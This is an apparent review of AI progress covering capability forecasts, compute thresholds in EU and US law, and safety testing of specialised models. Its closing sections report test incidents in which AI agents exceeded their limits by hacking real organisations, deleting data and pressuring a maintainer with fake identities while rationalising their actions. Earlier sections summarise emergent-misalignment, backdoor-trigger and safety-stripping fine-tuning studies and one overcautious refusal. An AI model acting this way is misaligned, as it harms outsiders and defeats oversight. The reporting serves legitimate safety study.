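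The models did worse on the tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. They had improved at this, though. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

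### Real work is harder than the test

METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different horizons. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A software horizon of 16 hours is therefore no reason to expect an agent to manage 16 hours of legal or laboratory work.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores every task, that no task involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also thinks the group of people METR measured was too small and too unrepresentative. He concludes that the test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

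Agents have also improved on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can convert these figures into rough time horizons with METR's formula by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. That is close to the recent pace on METR's test, though the horizons here are far shorter.

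The same calculation gives a much smaller gain at 80% success, where the horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This result is less certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. However, it agrees with Naam's estimate that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google's agents is about nine minutes. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown much more slowly since June than forecasts based on METR's test implied.

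Forecasters sometimes estimate time horizons for new models from their scores on the Epoch index, counting every five points as one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Naam calculates that these estimates are 33 times the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the work well may be up to ten times as fast. Messy tasks and unclear goals probably account for much of the rest.

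Agents may therefore be improving quickly at tasks they sometimes complete without becoming much more reliable. That progress will still benefit a company that can easily check the results. But a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs reliability, and it would get the wrong forecast from the headline trend, which tracks the length of tasks that agents complete 50% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning was expected to slow down

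The main argument for slower growth is that reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate once it takes up a large share of the training budget. On this view, the doubling time for task horizons should return from about three and a half months to about seven by the end of 2026. Even after growth slowed, two years at the faster rate would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

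METR's time-horizon estimates make it unlikely, but not impossible, that growth slowed to one doubling every seven months after Claude Opus 4.5. METR put that model's horizon at 320 minutes, so at the slower rate the next leading model should have reached a little over eight hours by May 2026. METR's central estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least twice that, but the bottom of its interval was 8.5 hours.

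The stronger evidence against a slowdown comes from inside the companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up it found at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in research. OpenAI's agents kept improving on real research tasks until at least October.

The argument about reinforcement learning may still be correct. Pretraining began improving again in 2026, and AI took over more of the research. Either change could have made up for a smaller contribution from reinforcement learning. The forecast failed because it was based on only one source of progress.

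### Most forecasters expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

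| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Most forecasters | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
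| AI researchers | AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, who considered problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario known for depicting very rapid progress, underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But its authors estimate that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

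Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and some of his own were informal, so his review is not a neutral sample. But he includes his mistakes and notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, made a similar error despite following METR's data closely. In January 2026, when the leading model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

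Part of the error came from underestimating general progress. In early 2025 Todd did not know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has roughly doubled its odds of success, so another improvement of the same size takes it to nearly 8%, not 6%.

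Todd's forecasts were wrong by different amounts in different fields, whereas a mistake about the overall pace should have made them wrong by similar amounts. He predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies looked too high. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, but models reached 94% more than three years before then.

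Mathematics stands out because a program can check many answers, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. Todd had also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. Forecasters underestimated AI in general, but their largest errors came from underestimating how far it would advance in a particular field.

### How to make these forecasts more useful

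A forecast should at least give a range. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview and doubling times of four to seven months imply a horizon of 28 to 440 hours a year later. A single figure of 128 hours would hide the uncertainty in both the starting point and the doubling time. Even with a range this wide, a company could plan for both ends, for example by preparing to supervise agents on jobs that take a person several weeks.

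Forecasting whether agents can do a particular job also requires testing them on that job. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An average would mislead someone planning to automate any of the three. The tests should also measure whether agents are as reliable as the user needs, since the length of tasks they can complete 50% of the time can grow at a very different rate from the length they can complete 80% of the time.

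Forecasters should also state which harness they assume. When METR moved its original tasks to different testing software, its task-length estimate for GPT-4o fell from nine minutes to six, while its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Chance explains some of these changes, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. Outsiders can't predict what future harnesses will add, but they can revise the forecast when a better harness appears.

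Finally, a forecast should state how much the user can spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an agent achieves more improvement than a person and above which it achieves less. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

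METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and estimated expenditure horizons from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. On these figures, a laboratory with $1,000 to spend on such a problem might do best to use one of the two stronger agents, but with $10,000 it would do better to hire a person. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do much better.

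## Do laws and safety tests for general models reach their specialised versions?

When a company specialises a general model, regulators need to know whether the result is a new model and who is responsible for it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States rely mainly on how much computation was used in training to decide this. Safety testers need to know which of the original model's test results still apply, and developers mostly decide for themselves which tests to repeat.

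### How the EU defines a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text (including code) or speech, or turn written prompts into images or video. Developers typically use about 10²³ FLOP to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data.

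The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually general. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give the final interpretation.

The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangerous abilities,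 reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A provider can't keep a model out of the systemic-risk group by pointing to its safeguards. Selling the model only to approved customers may help the provider meet its duties, but doesn't remove them.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

The Commission treats all the training a developer does after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this reading, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI made by training its general model GPT-5.5 further on life-science data, is a later stage of GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 has systemic risk, OpenAI has to assess the risks of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 too.

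A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For ordinary training, this means training on more than a third as many tokens as the original. The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same data takes more computation for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat identical modifications differently depending on the model's size.

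If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. A modifier that becomes a new provider has to document only the modification. But if the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the stricter duties.

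Few companies will reach the limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines justify the one-third limit partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's risks. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but experiments with fine-tuning give reason to doubt that.

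### California and New York set a higher threshold

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these as broadly trained, adaptable models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

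| Rule | Training computation | Does later training count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP, plus language, image or video output | Yes |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Yes |

Both state laws count computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by moving computation from pretraining to later stages. Both also address catastrophes, such as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

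The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also covers specialised versions directly. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, and a large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks in that report. However, each large developer sets out in its own safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

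Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the first version of New York's law also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Lawmakers removed that clause, so a small specialised model distilled from a frontier model now falls outside the law unless its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

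### Some specialised uses have their own rules

The EU also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, however little computation it took to train the model. This category covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and meet accuracy standards.

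These rules cover many specialised systems that the rules for general-purpose models do not. For instance, the list includes access to self-employment, so the small models that Upwork uses to match freelancers to jobs could be classed as high-risk if they operate in the EU.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for products on 2 August 2028.

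### A protein model falls outside all of these rules

ESMC 6B, a protein model from the research organisation Biohub, predicts amino acids that have been hidden in a protein sequence. Biohub built on it to make ESMFold2, the specialised model that predicts protein structures far better than OpenAI's general models do.

According to Biohub's *ESMC*, training ESMC 6B took 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the EU's first threshold. But the model does not generate language, images or video, so it fails the test's other condition. The Commission focuses on language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason about many subjects, which weakens any argument that protein sequences count as text because people write them in letters. Even if they did count, ESMC 6B would probably come under the exception for narrow models.

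The American laws do not cover ESMC either, because its training used about 1/420 of their compute threshold. Protein design is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Therefore, none of these rules requires Biohub to test whether ESMC could help someone cause harm.

Even so, Biohub evaluated the model on tasks relevant to misuse before releasing the weights. Its own online platform restricts searches and sequences related to controlled pathogens and toxins, but people who download the weights can run them without that filter.

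The gap may not matter for ESMC, which Biohub judged safe to release. But a protein model trained with 100 times as much computation would also fall outside the EU's general-purpose rules, wherever the threshold was set, because its output would still be proteins.

### A coding model can make its developer a provider

Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, gives a different result. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15.5 trillion tokens and continued for roughly another 15 trillion to make K2.5. The model uses 32 billion weights per token, so its pretraining took about

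6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The European Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Kimi uses only some of its weights for each token, so the calculation has to count only these active weights. Counting all 1.04 trillion would give 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 30 times the correct figure.

Cursor estimates that 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5 came after the Kimi base was trained. If the base accounts for the other 15%, the total is about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Cursor's part is about 3.3 × 10²⁵. Cursor would then have used 5.7 times as much computation as the base did, and a third as much would have been enough to make it a provider. The total would be nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although Kimi's pretraining was below that threshold.

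These figures are rough, partly because Cursor has not published a breakdown of the 85%. Tests of the model and failed experiments would not count under the guidelines. The computation used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning probably counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold, but it is less clear whether it counts towards the one-third limit. Still, Cursor's share would have to be 17 times smaller to fall below that limit.

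Cursor would probably have a weak case if it argued that Composer is too narrow to be a general-purpose model, even though its co-founder says the model won't help with taxes. The Commission's examples of narrow models each do one thing, such as enlarging images or playing chess, while a coding agent reads instructions, plans, searches and writes many kinds of program.

Composer 2.5 would not be a frontier model under California's or New York's law, because its 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations are below the threshold of 10²⁶. A company that specialised a much larger model might not be covered either. New York's law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, and a company that makes a small addition to another developer's frontier model arguably does neither.

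Most companies that specialise a model are far below these limits. A law firm that trained Kimi K2.5 on a billion tokens of contracts would use about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 of the compute used to train the original model. It would have to train on about ten trillion tokens to count as a provider.

### Computation is easier to measure than danger

The best argument for a computation threshold is that a developer can apply it before training starts. Large runs take months to plan, so a company knows roughly how much computation it will use, but it can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists. Computation also combines the number of weights and the amount of data into one figure. A high threshold spares small companies the cost of proving that their models are harmless.

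The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for ability. Better data and model designs let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If that figure includes all training after the initial run, those models were not frontier models under either state law.

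The thresholds also miss abilities that come from the inference compute a customer pays for or from the tools in a harness. In distillation, the EU counts the computation used to generate private training data, but not the far larger amount used to train the model that generated it. A specialist model such as ESMC can also be very capable in one field after comparatively little training.

The one-third rule has a related weakness, since a modification can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

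An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning the largest models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The threshold would have been easier to apply than the EU's fraction, because people modifying a model would not have needed to know how much computation was used to train the original. But like the EU's fraction, it would have missed modifications that use little computation, such as this one.

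The European Commission can correct some of these mistakes by placing a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk group because of its abilities, changing the thresholds or adding benchmarks. The American laws are less flexible. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 by excluding models below the threshold and removing a provision that would have let the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to the law in annual reports starting in 2028.

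Training computation is therefore a reasonable way to decide which general models need a closer look, but a poor one for specialised models, because their risks depend much more on the field. A regulator concerned about protein design would learn more from testing what a model can design than from measuring the computation used to train it.

### When a specialised model can rely on old tests

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gives detailed results for biology and chemistry but few for other areas because, OpenAI says, the model's other abilities are comparable to those of GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the model's cybersecurity ability was at or below GPT-5.5's level. It relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 for the risk that the model could speed up AI research, because the extra training data concerned biology.

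The original model's score can serve as an approximate upper limit for abilities that the extra training did not target. Training on genomics, for example, is unlikely to make a model much better at designing AI systems, and catastrophic forgetting may make it worse. But specialised training sometimes helps outside its field, so it is worth repeating a sample of the old tests.

The more extra training a model receives, the less reason there is to rely on the original model's test results. Kimi's results would be a poor guide to Composer 2.5, because Cursor used several times as much computation as Moonshot and trained the model to act as an agent.

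Results from tests of ability also carry over to specialised versions more reliably than results from tests of behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse advanced biology questions. OpenAI says the model received the same safety training as GPT-5.5 and still refuses requests for help with biological weapons or malicious hacking. But the system card gives no figures for refusals outside biology, which would be the most direct evidence that the change affected only biology questions.

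GPT-Rosalind-6 is a simpler case because it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. It can do anything Astra can do, given the same tools and inference compute. OpenAI needed to test the new limits on what the model will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as well as biology.

### Refusals can hide what a model knows

One of OpenAI's biology tests consists of multiple-choice questions about the knowledge needed to create a biological threat. OpenAI wrote it with the biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific and has never published the questions, so models should not have seen the answers in training. Infobae reports the results for the two versions of GPT-6.

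| Model | Questions refused | Correct, counting refusals as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have the same weights, and GPT-Rosalind-6's higher score in the second column seems to come entirely from refusing fewer questions, not from knowing more about dangerous biology. If we divide each score by the share of questions the model did not refuse, Astra gets 89% and GPT-Rosalind-6 gets 86%. These figures are approximate, because OpenAI took each model's most common answer over 32 attempts and may have counted refusals differently.

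OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to avoid underestimating models that often refuse. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% this way, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "high" capability. With that adjustment, the model passed the threshold on three of the four biology tests, and OpenAI classified it as high risk.

For Astra, the adjustment gives an upper estimate of roughly 92%, and counting refusals as wrong gives a lower estimate of 63%. An examiner who could test only the public product would not know whether Astra was above or below the 80% threshold.

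A better method is to test a version that does not refuse, which evaluators call a "helpful-only" or "railfree" model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that such a model has neither outside filters nor the refusals learned in training. This version's score shows what the model can do, and the public version's refusals show how well the safeguards work.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, used this method on GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one underlying model with all its safeguards, with only its external biology filters switched off, and with no safeguards. An early version refused every request for help in evading biosecurity screening when the filters were on, but rarely refused when SecureBio switched them off.

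Testing only the finished product would have missed that weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the filters. Learned refusals matter especially in specialised versions, because their developers may remove an outside filter on purpose. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI did not use automatic monitors to block unsafe answers in real time, so it depended more on the refusals the model had learned.

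Test settings can also distort a comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, it lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on another SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had used web search and the other models in the comparison had not.

### Narrow training can change unrelated behaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the task it was trained on. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged whether each answer was misaligned, for example because it praised violence or said that AI should enslave people.

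| Training | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4o) | 0% |
| Secure code | 0% |
| Insecure code, requested for a security class | About 0% |
| Insecure code, with no warning | 20% |

The third row is important because the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason. The researchers concluded that the model had learned something from the apparent intention behind the code, as well as how to write it.

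The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaved, because the researchers selected the eight questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. An open coding model with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers to the eight selected questions about 5% of the time.

Ordinary safety tests might not detect this. In another experiment, the model's training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. After training, the model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the trigger was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was not.

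Later studies found the effect with other kinds of data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect, so developers can often repair the damage with little extra training once someone notices it.

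All of these experiments used harmful training data, and training a model on sound medical advice would probably not have the same effect. But harmless data can weaken safety too. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to more than 30%. These models are old, and developers may now preserve safety training better.

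This is a reason to repeat tests of honesty and refusals after specialised training, even when the subject seems unrelated, but it is not evidence that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 behaves badly. The law is unlikely to require a downstream company to repeat these tests. A company modifying Kimi K2.5 would have to train it on about ten trillion tokens to become a provider in the EU, whereas the 6,000 examples would contain three million if they averaged 500 tokens each.

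### Companies can choose who uses a specialised model

A developer that lets a model answer more questions on dangerous topics can limit who uses it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI at first offered GPT-Rosalind only to approved businesses in the United States. Applicants had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users.

In May 2026, OpenAI extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biological defence (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). In September, it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide (update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026).

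Customers also have to provide some of the safeguards. Infobae reports that a qualified person must review GPT-Rosalind-6's results before they inform an experiment, a publication or an important decision. The model is not available in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and API access needs separate approval.

OpenAI monitors GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for signs of weapons work, hacking or use outside the customer's approved purpose, and can withdraw access. But no automatic monitor blocks answers in real time, so an approved user who meant harm might get a useful answer before anyone intervened. The safeguards therefore depend on OpenAI's vetting and the customer's own security.

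Anthropic does much the same with Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. This lets both companies offer experts more help without giving it to everyone, and change the limits without retraining the model.

Safeguards can also hinder legitimate researchers who lack special access. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Bede, 2026) describes asking several models how a laboratory technique removes human cells and their DNA from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. The molecular biologist who wrote the question scored two of the open-weight models' answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%.

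This was one question about routine science with one judge, so it does not show that open models are as capable as restricted ones on dangerous subjects. But restricting one company's model gives little protection if a comparable model will answer the same question for anyone.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Restricting access to a model doesn't work once its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy them, run the model without its external filters, and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place.

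According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the data reversed only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking and ordinary programming overlap, and a model that can find and fix a flaw already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Someone with the open weights could also train the model on the removed data.

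The method may work better where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material on biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. They could still use dangerous information when researchers included it in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web might recover some of what the developer removed.

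## How are deployed agents overseen?

A company can test a model before release, but it can't test everything that customers will later connect to it. The same model might answer questions in one office and send emails, edit files and spend money in another. If a model only returns text, a person usually reads it before anything else happens, but an agent's harness carries out the model's requests straight away, so a mistake can do harm before anyone sees it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that an agent with more access can do more harm if it acts wrongly.

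### What each party can see and stop

Suppose a hotel uses an agent to answer guests' emails, change bookings and pay refunds. The hotel bought the agent from a software company, which built the harness and pays an AI developer for access to the model.

A storm closes the airport, and a hotel guest emails to ask for a refund. The harness sends the model her email, the hotel's refund policy and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to refund her booking, and the harness passes it to the hotel's payment provider. The policy allows refunds only for guests who ask. But the agent then looks up everyone due to arrive that night and refunds another 40 bookings at $300 each, which costs the hotel $12,000 in a couple of minutes.

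| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Text going into the model and coming out | Single outputs, or the software company's whole account |
| Software company | Every tool call and its result | Any type of action, by changing the harness |
| Hotel | Its own policy, bookings and bank account | The agent's access to its systems |
| Guests | An unexpected refund | Nothing |

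The developer's filters screen for subjects such as hacking, and 40 refunds look like ordinary customer service. The software company could have required a manager's approval after the third refund in an hour, but it can't know whether this hotel wanted to be generous. The hotel's manager knows this and can cut off the agent's access to the hotel's payment account, but may not check until morning.

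Each of the three companies could have prevented the loss, so each can blame the other two. The developer's model misread the policy, the software company set no limit, and the hotel gave an agent free use of its money. Laws that rely on computation thresholds put most of their duties on the developer, which in this case knew the least about what had gone wrong.

Responsibility can be unclear even within one company. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their use of coding agents. The researchers found a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is finished, but none that can withdraw it. The companies may well have assigned that job privately.

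### Agents attacked real systems during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer review. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. The exercises were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard for such tests.

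| Model | What it did | What its written reasoning said |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The internet was simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | The company was real, but part of the exercise |
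| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | The internet was a replica, until the model concluded that it was real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had since rerun the models from points in the original records, changing the evidence the models saw each time. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

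Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the exercise. It also said that nothing in its pre-release tests had suggested misbehaviour this serious.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access, so that they would have the same resources as a human attacker, and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The institute asked the agents to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the challenge had no permitted solution.

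AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

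In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of why this had happened. Its researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its progress up to the attack and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to say the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When they asked whether attacking would be harmful, the model often said it would. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and found similar behaviour in other models, including GPT-6 Astra. AISI studied only cybersecurity tests and warns that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its actions.

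Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. So the behaviour varies a lot between models, and a developer may be able to train it away. But in Anthropic's simulation of the earlier package incident, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from about 80% for Mythos 5.

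These agents had instructions to hack something and no filters, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often an office assistant would misbehave. The incidents are much better evidence of how long an agent can act before anyone notices. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the affected organisations had not detected the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic did not find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August.

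### Limits on permissions work without anyone watching

The simplest safeguard is to withhold access that the agent doesn't need. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. AISI's agents likewise used an internet connection that AISI had given them for downloading tools, rather than breaking out of their sandbox.

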